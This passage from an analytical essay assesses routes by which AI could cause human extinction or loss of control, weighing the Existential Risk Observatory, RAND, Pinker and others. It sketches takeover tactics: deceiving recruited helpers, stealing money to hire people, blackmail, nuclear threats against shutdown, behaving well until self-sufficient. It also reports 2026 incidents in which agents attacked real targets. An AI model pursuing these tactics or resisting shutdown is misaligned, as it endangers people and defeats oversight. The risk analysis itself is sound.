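An AI without a body needs people to carry, build, connect and repair things, but it might need only a few. Recruiting a few people avoids most of the limits on mass persuasion. If the AI can find the rare person who will do what it asks right away, it doesn't matter that the average person moves by ten points and drifts back within months. In one of Martin's scenarios, technically skilled people are easily recruited for attacks meant to kill on a large scale.

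The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan, including trained scientists, and its leader preached that the end of the world was near. In 1995, members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring thousands. Loyal helpers were not enough for a larger massacre, because the cult never managed to make an effective enough weapon. A superintelligence might supply the expertise that Aum lacked, so the low death toll is only limited reassurance.

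Helpers don't have to share the AI's aim or even know about it. In 2017, two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Malaysia, and he died soon afterwards. Both said they thought they were taking part in a prank for a television show. An AI could likewise divide a dangerous project into harmless-looking jobs and pay a different person to do each one. It would only have to deceive them about the work's purpose, which is much easier than persuading them to support a murderous cause.

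There is already some evidence that invented people can influence what real people do. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to create seven fake reporters and to try to place almost 100 fabricated stories. According to Ahmed, legitimate news outlets published some of the stories. Humans ran that operation, but in July 2026 AI agents invented identities of their own when they pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code, which he refused to do.

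People who refuse to help are a serious problem for an AI recruiting in secret, because they may report it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI approached 10 million people with a plainly dangerous request. If one in 100,000 agreed and one in 1,000 reported it to the police, the AI would have 100 helpers and the police would have 10,000 reports. The AI would do better to approach a few carefully chosen people or to disguise the work, but disguise becomes harder as a project grows and its parts start to fit together. Suppliers, banks and colleagues might notice something odd.

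Misinformation could also add to the harm from malware and war by weakening the response to them. False repair orders could send crews to the wrong substations after a cyberattack, and forged warnings could drive people away from places that still had food. An AI might also persuade the public that it was harmless, or convince its operators that shutting it down would cost lives. Each lie would need to work for only a few days or on a few people, which is roughly what the experiments suggest AI could do well.

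An AI that depended on human helpers could not kill everyone without losing the people who ran its power stations and replaced its broken parts. It would need at least thousands of them, and they would need food, medicine and safety for their families. Until machines could do all their work, the AI would have to keep these helpers alive, and there might be enough of them to continue the species.

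## Attacks combined, and the loss of human control before extinction

An AI that wanted humanity gone could take control first, as conquerors usually do, instead of killing everyone in one attack. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, made this argument in 2025 in reply to RAND researchers who had asked whether an AI could kill every human through nuclear war, disease or extreme heating. The Observatory said that gaining control requires far less killing than extinction does, and that an AI in control could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

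Other researchers treat loss of control as a danger in its own right. Russell, Kahneman and colleagues (2023) list an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems alongside large-scale social harm and malicious use. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, so the argument concerns future ones.

### The surrender of the Netherlands

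The Observatory's main example is the German bombing of Rotterdam on 14 May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. That evening the Dutch commander ordered most of his troops to lay down their arms. By the Observatory's calculation, killing about 0.01 percent of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants was enough to make the country surrender. The same share of the world's population today would be about a million people.

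But German troops had also invaded four days before the bombing, had broken through the main Dutch defensive line and already held the south of Rotterdam. More than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died in the fighting, and Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht next. Britain, which was not invaded, kept fighting through much worse bombing. The Blitz killed about 43,000 people there in 1940 and 1941, or 0.09 percent of the population, seven times the share of the Dutch population killed in the bombing of Rotterdam.

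An AI would therefore need some equivalent of an occupying army. It might have robots, or human soldiers and police who followed its orders, perhaps without knowing where the orders came from. It might also control something people can't do without, such as the distribution of food. During the Blitz, Germany could bomb British cities but not occupy them, and an AI that could black out a city but had nobody to send there would be in much the same position.

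The occupation that followed supports the Observatory's other claim, that killing becomes much easier once somebody controls a population. The Germans governed largely through Dutch officials, whose detailed population registers helped the Germans find Jews. The Germans murdered about 102,000 of the country's 140,000 Jews. More than a quarter survived, many of them in hiding, and Allied armies ended the occupation after five years. A worldwide AI regime would have no outside enemy, so it could last much longer.

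The Dutch also believed that most of them would live when they surrendered. People who knew that an AI meant to kill them all would gain nothing by surrendering, so the AI would have to hide its aim.

An AI might also seek control without aiming to kill anyone. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, explains instrumental convergence, the theory that very different goals lead to the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. In an example attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine told to prove a mathematical conjecture takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. If the theory is right, an AI would not need RAND's first condition, the aim of causing extinction, to take over. It might form that aim later, or take the land and energy that people need to live.

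The theory doesn't show that any particular system would behave like this. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the best-known mathematical results on the subject concern ideal decision-makers under specific assumptions. A trained system may behave quite differently.

### How the pathways could support one another

An AI trying to gain control could combine hacking, persuasion and nuclear threats. Hacking can directly affect only what is connected to a computer, but the Observatory suggests that an AI might hack banks or cryptocurrency exchanges to steal money, then hire people for any work it could not do itself. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. That would pay 10,000 people $50,000 a year for three years, although thieves lose part of such a sum in laundering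 it.

An AI would also learn from stolen messages which people are in debt, whom they trust and how their friends write. It could probably use this to persuade or blackmail people far more effectively than the chatbots that talked to strangers for a few minutes in experiments. The people it recruited could then help with further hacking, for example by giving it access to a network with no internet connection.

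Nuclear weapons might be more useful to a superintelligent AI as a threat than as a way of killing. If it controlled a few warheads, it could threaten to destroy a city whenever somebody tried to switch it off. As long as it did not have to fire them, the power stations and data centres it relied on would stay intact. But it would have to prove that it controlled the warheads, and a government convinced by the proof would try to disable them by hand.

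The blogger arcaderhetoric argues in *Extinction Attacks* that an attempt at extinction would involve many steps, each giving people another chance to detect it and respond. A weapon meant to kill billions might kill only hundreds of millions, because the attacker could not rehearse properly, and the survivors would then know what they were fighting. An AI that could gain control quietly would therefore be taking an unnecessary risk by attacking openly.

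RAND's researchers, quoted in The Sociable, wrote that a capable adversary might use several methods together. For instance, a disease might not have to kill more than 99 percent of people if nuclear strikes then hit any surviving population centres.

How much a combination adds depends on whether the methods kill different people. Suppose a blackout and a nuclear war would each kill 90 percent of humanity. If the two sets of deaths were independent, 1 percent of people, or 82 million, would survive both. If both killed the same people, 10 percent, or 820 million, would survive. The number of survivors would probably be closer to 820 million, because city dwellers who eat food from distant farms are vulnerable to both, while a herding community far from any city is fairly safe from either. Such a community would also be hard to reach with misinformation. RAND's combination is more dangerous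 because a disease can spread to people whom bombs and blackouts miss.

### Why the routes are not independent

Studying one route at a time can make the total risk look too small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has three independent routes to taking control, each with a 2 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.02)³ ≈ 0.059

or 5.9 percent, almost three times the chance for a single route. This matters much less if every route is nearly hopeless. Three routes to extinction with a chance of 1 in 100,000 each would give a total of only about 3 in 100,000.

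The three routes are also unlikely to be independent, because each requires the AI to have a reason to attack, avoid detection and outwit the people defending against it. If these shared requirements made all three routes succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success would fall back to 2 percent, but the chance of all three succeeding would rise 2,500-fold, from 1 in 125,000 to 1 in 50.

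The routes can also make one another more harmful. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the average losses from separate dangers can be added, even if the dangers are not independent, but only if each estimate already allows for the effects of the others. An estimate of deaths from a blackout usually assumes that repair crews can work. They might not be able to during a nuclear war, so adding a blackout estimate to a war estimate would give too low a total.

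### What an AI needs to keep running

RAND's fourth condition was that an AI must be able to carry on without humans. Present systems are far from this. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, mostly from hardware faults. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest details. Those machines need parts from suppliers in many countries.

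A worldwide blackout or nuclear war would cut these supply lines. Data centres usually hold enough fuel to run their generators for a few days at most. An AI that had secured its own power station could last much longer, but its chips would still wear out and somebody would have to replace them.

The replacement workers could be people or robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2024. Most repeat a fixed task in a space that people have arranged for them. At the Japanese company Fanuc, robots have built other robots for up to 30 days without supervision, but people still supply the parts and make repairs. Companies have also begun to make humanoid robots by the thousand, mainly for research, demonstrations and simple jobs such as moving boxes. These robots could not run a power station for years, let alone build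 a chip factory.

Drones that can find and kill people are far more common than robots that can repair a damaged transformer. Ukraine alone makes millions of drones a year. An AI with drones but no robot workforce could hunt survivors only until it ran out of batteries and spare parts.

The Observatory thinks RAND was too strict in requiring capable robots, since an AI could hire or persuade people instead. That is a good objection if the AI wants to take control, but an AI that killed everyone while it still relied on human workers would lose the labor it needed.

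An AI that needed to stay in operation would therefore have a strong reason to wait. The delay would give people time to discover its plans, but the AI would also have good reason to behave well in the meantime, so years of good behaviour would be weak evidence that it was safe. An AI that did not care about its own survival could attack at any time. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an AI might not need to keep operating, for instance because its task was complete or another system could take over. But an AI that destroyed its own power supply early in the attack could not go after the survivors.

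Companies might remove this obstacle without meaning to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could slowly lose influence to AI, mentions a scenario in which groups of automated corporations form self-sufficient sectors of the economy. If businesses built mines, factories and power stations that ran entirely without people to save money, an AI that took over these facilities would meet RAND's fourth condition without having built anything in secret.

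### Collapse without a takeover

Society might also break down without any AI trying to take control. Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risk, a sudden catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. A decisive catastrophe has one source, which reaches almost every important system and keeps gaining power. Accumulative harms come from many different AI systems, each damaging part of society, and they build up because problems in one part worsen those in another.

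Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. The economy has split into American and Chinese blocs, and fake videos and propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments busy with their own crises fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

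The story combines malware, misinformation and war, and gives a believable reason why people might fail to recover from an attack they could once have survived. After the 2025 blackout, Spain and Portugal restored power within a day with help from their neighbours and competent engineers. The blackout could have lasted much longer if the neighbours had been hostile and the public had believed the repair crews were saboteurs.

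In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) draws a related warning from research on industrial accidents. In complex and tightly connected systems, small failures can interact to cause a disaster even when each component seems to work as intended. Testing each AI product separately could therefore miss the danger.

Civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, but Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is far more connected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good reason to think that a collapse could spread around the world. But the people who depend least on those connections would suffer least, and it is unclear from the story how they would die. Kasirzadeh's claim covers any collapse without recovery, so it can be true even if many people survive.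 The gradual damage would make extinction more likely mainly by leaving people less able to withstand a later attack.

### Sienicki and Sienicki's failure-mode analysis

Engineers study how a system can fail and which barriers should stop each failure from causing harm. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* credits Barrett and Baum with an early proposal to apply this approach to AI using fault trees, diagrams that combine the ways a system can fail with failures of its protections. In an October 2026 article, Sienicki and Sienicki apply the same idea to both sudden disasters and gradual loss of control.

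They consider three permanent outcomes: human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and disempowerment, in which people survive but can never regain real influence over their future. They divide the probability of reaching at least one of these outcomes into two parts:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

E is any of the three outcomes, and C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helps to cause. Q is the chance of avoiding all three if C happens. The last term covers cases without C, such as a slow and peaceful transfer of power to machines.

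Sienicki and Sienicki give no numerical estimates. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe, a 5 percent chance that a catastrophe leads to a permanent loss, and a 2 percent chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe. The total chance of a permanent loss is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 percent, and four-fifths of it comes from cases without a catastrophe. An analysis limited to wars and blackouts would miss most of the risk. Much of that risk would be disempowerment, though, which leaves people alive. The Observatory argues that they would stay alive only as long as the AI allowed it.

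Sienicki and Sienicki describe a possible sequence of failures. Training leaves an AI with the wrong aims, tests miss the problem, and restrictions on the AI's access prove too weak. Regulators or managers allow it to operate, nobody stops it in time, and people can't preserve or rebuild what they need afterwards. A single effective barrier might be enough to prevent the worst outcome. If six independent barriers each failed one time in ten, all six would fail only one time in a million. But Sienicki and Sienicki warn against assuming independence, because several safeguards may rely on the same infrastructure, institutions or mistaken assumption.

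They also examine the common reply that people could switch a dangerous AI off. This often works for a program on a known machine, but it may fail if copies are running in several organisations, or if other people and systems have already acted on the AI's output. People may also hesitate to shut down a system that runs hospitals or payments unless they have another way to provide those services. This reliance could give some protection even to an AI that still needed humans for repairs.

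The framework is most useful as a list of what someone must prove to show that AI could cause extinction. It can't be used to estimate how likely extinction is, because its formulas contain no measured values, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't follow any scenario through to the death of the last survivor.

### Whether anyone can test these claims

People who expect extinction often say that a superintelligence would find methods that humans can't imagine, a claim that no evidence could count against. If researchers showed that nuclear war would leave survivors, a believer could say that the AI would use something else, and could say the same about every other method they examined. Chin observes that even prominent warnings about extinction tend to be vague and to rest on reasoning from general principles, with few concrete steps. The Observatory concedes that its own account of losing control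 is speculative and that calculations would do little to prove or disprove it.

Its defence is that RAND's method also relies on a doubtful assumption, that researchers can predict what something much more intelligent than they are would do. The Observatory says RAND gave no reason why a future AI should limit itself to three known threats. This argument has some merit. In 1900, even a careful survey of all known weapons would not have included the atomic bomb. But even 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably not kill everyone. The possibility of unknown methods is a good reason not to set the risk at zero, but it doesn't support any particular estimate above zero.

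Testing individual steps is more productive. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, how often they can then stop it, and how often essential services recover after a disruption. The incidents of 2026 provide some early evidence about detection, and it is mostly discouraging. The UK's AI Security Institute took three days to notice that its agents were attacking real targets, and Anthropic found its models' break-ins only when it reviewed old test runs. Once people noticed, they generally stopped the agents quickly.

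These results may not apply to a superintelligence, which would probably be much better at hiding and at resisting shutdown. Recovery from a local failure is also weak evidence about recovery from a worldwide one. Still, the case that people could lose control would be stronger if detection kept getting worse as models improved, and weaker if detection steadily got better.

Researchers could also watch for progress towards RAND's fourth condition. If robots kept a data centre and its power station running for several years, making all the spare parts and doing all the repairs, that would be strong evidence that an AI could survive without people. If companies repeatedly tried and failed to build such a system, an AI that killed everyone would probably destroy itself too.

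## The objection that every pathway needs human negligence

Before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, some of its users had left their login credentials exposed. Before American forces set out to intercept a Chinese ship, an analyst had circulated a chatbot's mistake as an intelligence report. It is reasonable to look at such cases and decide that the real problem is human carelessness. As an argument against extinction by AI, this objection has three steps:

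1. An AI can do great harm only if people connect it to dangerous systems, leave flaws for it to exploit, or believe it without checking.
2. Careful people would not do any of these things.
3. The danger therefore lies in people, who can avoid it by taking more care.

### Clever designers and foolish mistakes

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the best-known version of the objection in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and restated it the next year in the essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He argues in the essay that stories about an AI destroying humanity through a badly chosen goal refute themselves. The designers would have to be gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but "so idiotic that they would give it control of the universe" without testing it, and the machine would have to be brilliant enough to rewire human brains but too stupid to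 understand what its makers meant.

The history of accident prevention also supports Pinker's argument. Since the first half of the twentieth century, death rates from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95 percent, because governments and engineers studied the accidents and changed their rules and designs. Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon’s hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019) quotes him pointing out that even his food processor has a safety guard.

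Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) makes this objection, stating that AI models "do not do anything unless they are told to by humans". But an obedient machine is not safe if people give it the wrong instructions, and the commentary itself warns that developers can specify a task badly. In one example, developers rewarded a program for collecting points in a computer race, and it learned to go round in circles collecting them instead of finishing.

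Pinker's claim about the machine's stupidity is the weaker half of his argument. He says in the same essay that being smart is not the same as wanting something, so a smart machine need not want power. By the same reasoning, it could understand exactly what its makers meant and still pursue something else. In one of the accidental break-ins of 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that its target was real and continued the break-in.

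The computer scientist Stuart Russell challenged the other half in a debate with Pinker, published as the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020). Russell called it optimistic to think people could simply test such a system before using it. Intel tested its Pentium chip's arithmetic on billions of examples and still missed a fault that caused some wrong answers. Testing a superintelligence would be far harder, because testers would need to know how its actions would affect the whole world.

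Pinker replied that nobody would give a machine a single goal and ignore everything else. Russell thought the number of goals made no difference, because any list of goals amounts to a ranking of possible futures and will always leave something out. Nobody would think to include the colour of the sky, for instance, but many people would be upset if a machine changed it. Pinker conceded that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of AI researchers, though he still found the disaster stories too far-fetched to be useful in engineering. Russell did not think extinction particularly plausible, because he expected early warnings to lead people to restrict the technology.

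The incidents of 2026 support Russell on testing. Pinker assumed that people would test a system before giving it power, and the companies were doing that when misconfigured evaluations let their models attack real organisations. A test can be dangerous if the system is capable enough to escape it.

### Four things that people call negligence

In law, negligence usually means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for this in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

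B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that a $1 million precaution would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster. The expected loss is $10 million, so leaving out the precaution would be negligent.

The formula includes everyone's losses, but a company deciding how much to spend on security may consider only its own. NotPetya cost its victims' customers more than the victims themselves, so a firm could have weighed its own costs carefully and still spent much too little.

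The word "negligence" can cover at least four different situations, and more care would not prevent all of them.

| Situation | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A utility never changes a default password | Training, inspections, fines |
| Accepted risk | An operator delays an update to keep a power station running | Spare capacity, liability for other people's losses |
| Delegation under competition | A state automates its response because a rival is faster | Agreements that both sides can check |
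| Being outwitted despite due care | Officers compare two sensors, and both carry forged data | Independent evidence, more time, limits on what AI can do |

Sienicki and Sienicki similarly distinguish between misaligned AI, harmful use, organisational failure and competitive deployment, which can have different causes and need different safeguards. The objection's second step is true of carelessness almost by definition, but not of the rest, because careful people do accept risks, respond to rivals and lose to cleverer opponents.

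Competition can lead people to do things they believe are dangerous. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), an interview with Russell, describes an unnamed head of an AI company who fears a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive thinks such a disaster may be the best we can hope for, because nothing else would bring about regulation. The executive also thinks any company boss who tried to slow down would lose their job. The account is second-hand, and these beliefs are convenient for somebody who wants to carry on. But if most of the executive's competitors believe the same things, urging each of them to be more careful will achieve little.

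### The argument from human frailty

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a broader version of the objection, called the Argument from Human Frailty. Frailty includes ignorance, bias, recklessness, selfishness and the failings of organisations, and it can affect how people design, use or regulate AI. According to the argument, AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with frailty, so reducing frailty would reduce the threat. Since people have other good reasons to reduce frailty, the argument goes, they need not devote many resources to studying superintelligence or AI takeovers.

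Swoboda and colleagues doubt that frailty is always necessary. Several groups of researchers might each work responsibly but produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender could reply that failing to coordinate, or combining the results without enough thought, is a frailty too. But if every bad outcome counts as proof of frailty, so does any harm from any technology, and no one can use the argument to decide what to do. This seems to be the main problem with the objection's first step. The step is close to true, because people build the AI and the systems it attacks, but that gives little reassurance.

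To reduce frailty, people would also have to know which mistakes matter most, and they would learn this partly by studying the scenarios they should neglect if the argument is right. Swoboda and colleagues add that people may not be able to overcome their limits well enough. Leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so completely about the danger that at least one side must be badly wrong.

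The last reply is that if a superintelligence does threaten humanity's existence, people will probably get only one attempt at the right response. The safety improvements Pinker describes came from accidents that left plenty of people alive to study them. People can still learn from smaller incidents, as they did from those of 2026, but the lessons would come from systems that were easier to catch than a superintelligence would be.

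### Checkpoints on the way to disaster

A related argument is that even if a superintelligence were hostile, people would have several chances to stop it. They could decide not to build it, which is what Pinker advises for a malevolent computer that nobody could tamper with ("Don't build one"). They could also keep control of the resources it needs, refuse to automate the whole economy, keep it away from weapons, and switch it off if it became dangerous.

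Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, and they find all but the first checkpoint unconvincing. The superintelligence would already exist by the time people reached the later checkpoints. It could make money on financial markets, manipulate the public, hack into weapons facilities and copy itself to many places before anybody tried to switch it off.

This argument probably overestimates what intelligence can do. Hacking into a military network would not provide valid launch codes, and an AI would still depend on human workers until it had its own robots, mines and factories, which are hard to build in secret. The physical checkpoints could therefore remain effective for quite a long time, provided people were watching for signs of trouble and had not already handed control of the facilities to AI for commercial reasons.

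The first checkpoint is the most useful, but it works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and agree not to. Swoboda and colleagues point out that new models have shown abilities that nobody predicted, and that developers understand little about how their models work internally. They also recall the open letter of March 2023 that asked AI laboratories to pause for six months. No laboratory did. One refusal doesn't prove that companies will always refuse, especially after a serious accident, but it shows that an opportunity to stop doesn't guarantee that they will.

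### Where the objection fits best

Malware attacks often begin with carelessness. The AI agents of 2026 relied heavily on exposed credentials and weak passwords, which their victims could easily have fixed. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had first reached the internet through a flaw that nobody had known about, and operators can't install a patch that doesn't exist yet. They may also have good reasons to delay fixing a known flaw. As AI gets better at finding unknown flaws, good security habits will protect operators less.

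The objection applies best when an AI could launch nuclear weapons only because a government had authorized it to. Officials would have to choose this arrangement, pay for it and connect the AI to the weapons, so it is unlikely to result from a small oversight such as a forgotten password. Only nine governments have nuclear weapons, and they can avoid this danger by not giving an AI that authority.

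Even then, "negligence" may be the wrong word for a decision to automate. A government might consider the risks at length and still automate to get faster retaliation or a more believable threat. According to some accounts, the Soviet system Perimeter was meant partly to make leaders less hasty, because they could wait out a doubtful warning, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. Careful people could support such a system for that reason and still make the world more dangerous.

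The objection is much weaker for a forged warning. An officer who sees the same attack on two separate sensors and reports it according to procedure has not been negligent, even if an intruder faked the attack. A president could guard against forged warnings by refusing to launch until a weapon had exploded, but that would be as much a choice about nuclear strategy as a matter of care.

Misinformation is different because it often works on people who could not reasonably have known better. The analyst in the case of the Chinese ship could have checked the chatbot's answer, but most people can't check most of what they believe about medicine, foreign countries or the economy, so they have to trust somebody. A courier who delivered a package for an AI, thinking the package held ordinary office equipment, would not have been careless either. Still, suspicion sometimes works very well, as it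 did when the software maintainer refused an AI agent's malicious code.

### How likely somebody's mistake is

An event that requires a human mistake can still be common. In his debate with Russell, Pinker mentioned that about 1.25 million people die in traffic accidents every year, while arguing that self-driving cars could save many of them. Most road accidents involve an avoidable mistake by a driver, and they keep killing people even though this is well known.

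The number of people who could make the mistake matters a great deal. Suppose that 50 operators run dangerous systems, that each has a 1 percent chance of a serious lapse in any year, and that the lapses are independent. The chance of at least one lapse in a year is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395

or 39.5 percent. Over ten years it is more than 99 percent. Each operator could truthfully say that it expected to go a century between lapses.

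If every operator became ten times more reliable, the yearly chance of a lapse would fall to 4.9 percent, but the chance over ten years would still be about 39 percent. Not every lapse would lead to harm, since many go unnoticed until somebody fixes them. AI makes it harder to rely on that luck. One of Anthropic's models scanned about 9,000 targets in a single test run, and a superintelligence could presumably check every operator for lapses continuously.

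### Normal accidents and nuclear weapons

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex, so small failures can combine in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators can't understand at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one step follows another so quickly that there is little chance to intervene. Perrow called such accidents normal, even if they are rare, because they follow from how the system is built.

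Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Their decision looks foolish in hindsight, but they did not know the valve was open. Perrow thought investigators blamed operators too readily in such cases.

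Another group of researchers studied organisations that handle dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists their recommendations, including backup systems, a strong safety culture, constant training, learning from near misses, and letting the people closest to a problem act on it. This research is the best evidence for the objection's third step, since it suggests that organisations can learn to be careful. But Dulac, Marais and Leveson argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that the findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

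The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons, which the military had the money, the discipline and strong reasons to handle carefully. In *The limits of safety*, he found a series of close calls in formerly classified archives and concluded that backups, discipline and learning had not made the arsenal safe. *Limits of safety* (1995), a conference abstract on the same research, gives three reasons: extra safety devices often create hidden ways for several parts to fail together, failures spread quickly from one system to another, and people with narrow interests resist learning from accidents.

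One of Sagan's cases shows how a safety measure can create danger. In the 1960s the United States kept a nuclear-armed bomber in the air near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if the base stopped communicating, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it. In January 1968 one of these planes caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base, without causing a nuclear explosion. If the plane had hit the base and a bomb had gone off, American commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment, as they would have in a Soviet attack.

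Critics of this view point out that there has never been an accidental nuclear war. Tertrais's *“On the brink”—really?* (2017) reviews dozens of alleged crises and technical incidents and concludes that the people in charge of nuclear weapons have nearly always been prudent, and that none of the incidents came very close to catastrophe. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* argues instead that the world has been lucky, and that on several occasions individuals prevented disaster by making their own decisions, often against protocol.

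The record can't settle this. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) have both had nuclear weapons for 77 years. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, they would have had a 46 percent chance of getting this far without one. A yearly chance of 10 percent is very hard to reconcile with the record, but the record is consistent with 1 percent, which would make a war more likely than not over a century. Andrew Bennett, a political scientist, adds that the number of publicly known close calls is only a lower bound, since governments keep others secret.

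Tertrais and Chatham House agree that human judgement mattered, whether they call it prudence or luck. This counts against the claim that the danger lies in people. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that the warning system was wrong. A government that replaced officers with software to reduce human error might lose the people who would have caught the software's mistakes.

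### Making single mistakes matter less

The objection is most useful as a guide to where prevention can work. It doesn't show that the risk is small, because people may fail to take the precautions it identifies, and some who do could still lose to a more capable opponent. But if human actions make most of the pathways possible, changing what people do, or the consequences of their mistakes, could block many of them.

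Making single mistakes harmless may help more than demanding that nobody makes one. If a disaster required at least three of the same 50 operators to lapse in the same year, each with a 1 percent chance of doing so, its probability would be about 1.4 percent, compared with 39.5 percent when one lapse is enough. Separate networks, independent sensors and a rule that several people must approve a dangerous action all reduce the risk that one lapse causes a disaster.

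The calculation assumes that the lapses are independent, and Sagan's warning applies to that assumption. If all 50 operators bought the same security software, a flaw in it could affect them all at once, and requiring three failures would give no extra protection. An AI could also make three lapses coincide by waiting until it had found a way into each system. Operators would need safeguards that differed from one another and would have to check them often enough to find a waiting intruder.

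## The objection that none of these dangers is specific to AI

Separate networks and independent sensors would hinder a human intruder as well as an AI, so one might object that these dangers have little to do with AI. Hackers cut off electricity in Ukraine almost seven years before the release of ChatGPT. The United States and the Soviet Union could already destroy each other's cities in the 1960s, and Rwandan broadcasters needed only a radio station to spread a lie that incited killing. On this view, the risks come from weapons, networks and institutions, and it is a mistake to call them AI risks.

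The objection mixes three claims:

1. AI is not necessary for the harm.
2. AI adds little to the probability of the harm.
3. The best remedies do not concern AI.

History shows that catastrophes don't require AI, but the other two claims don't follow from that. People who have never smoked also get lung cancer, but smokers are 15 to 30 times as likely to get it, and not smoking is the best protection. Sometimes the best remedy doesn't address the cause. Drought makes forest fires much more likely, but foresters can't make it rain, so they clear dead wood and watch for smoke.

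Even the claim that these dangers don't require AI is weaker for extinction than for catastrophe. RAND researchers quoted in The Sociable thought that only a deliberate attempt could plausibly cause extinction. Very few people have ever wanted that, and they would have to die too. So people might account for most of the risk of catastrophe and a hostile AI for most of the risk of extinction, although the risk of extinction from AI could still be tiny.

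### Measuring what AI adds

Whether AI adds much depends on the difference between two probabilities:

added risk = P(harm with AI) − P(harm without AI)

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call this difference marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, they apply the term more narrowly, to the danger that freely downloadable models add to that of closed models or older technology. They start with the existing risk and defences, then assess what the new models add, how easily people could defend against the addition, and which assumptions the answer depends on. They found that research at the time was insufficient to determine the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks. Tests of hacking ability have improved greatly since then, but estimating marginal risk also requires knowing what the same attacker could have done without the model.

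For nuclear war, take a yearly chance of 0.5 percent without AI and 0.8 percent with it, figures chosen only for the arithmetic. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one war is

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.095 without AI, and 1 − 0.992²⁰ ≈ 0.148 with it

or 9.5 percent and 14.8 percent. Someone who makes the objection could point out that almost two-thirds of the risk would exist anyway. But AI would also have added 5.3 percentage points, and if such a war killed a billion people on average, that would amount to 53 million expected deaths.

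AI could also lower the risk. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might help monitor arms control agreements, reduce misperception between governments and let them make binding commitments. If it brought the yearly chance down to 0.3 percent, the chance over 20 years would be 5.8 percent. But they also list ways it could raise the risk. Governments can count missiles but not AI capability, so two rivals might each believe they would win a war. A state might also fear that its enemy's AI was about to find its submarines, and strike first. James Fearon, a political scientist they cite, thinks countermeasures could protect the submarines, but the fear alone could make a government quicker to launch.

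A 0.5 percent yearly chance of war means one war every 200 years on average, and a 0.8 percent chance means one every 125 years. Telling the two apart from the historical record would take centuries of observation, so the only practical approach is to ask what AI changes at each step.

### What AI might change

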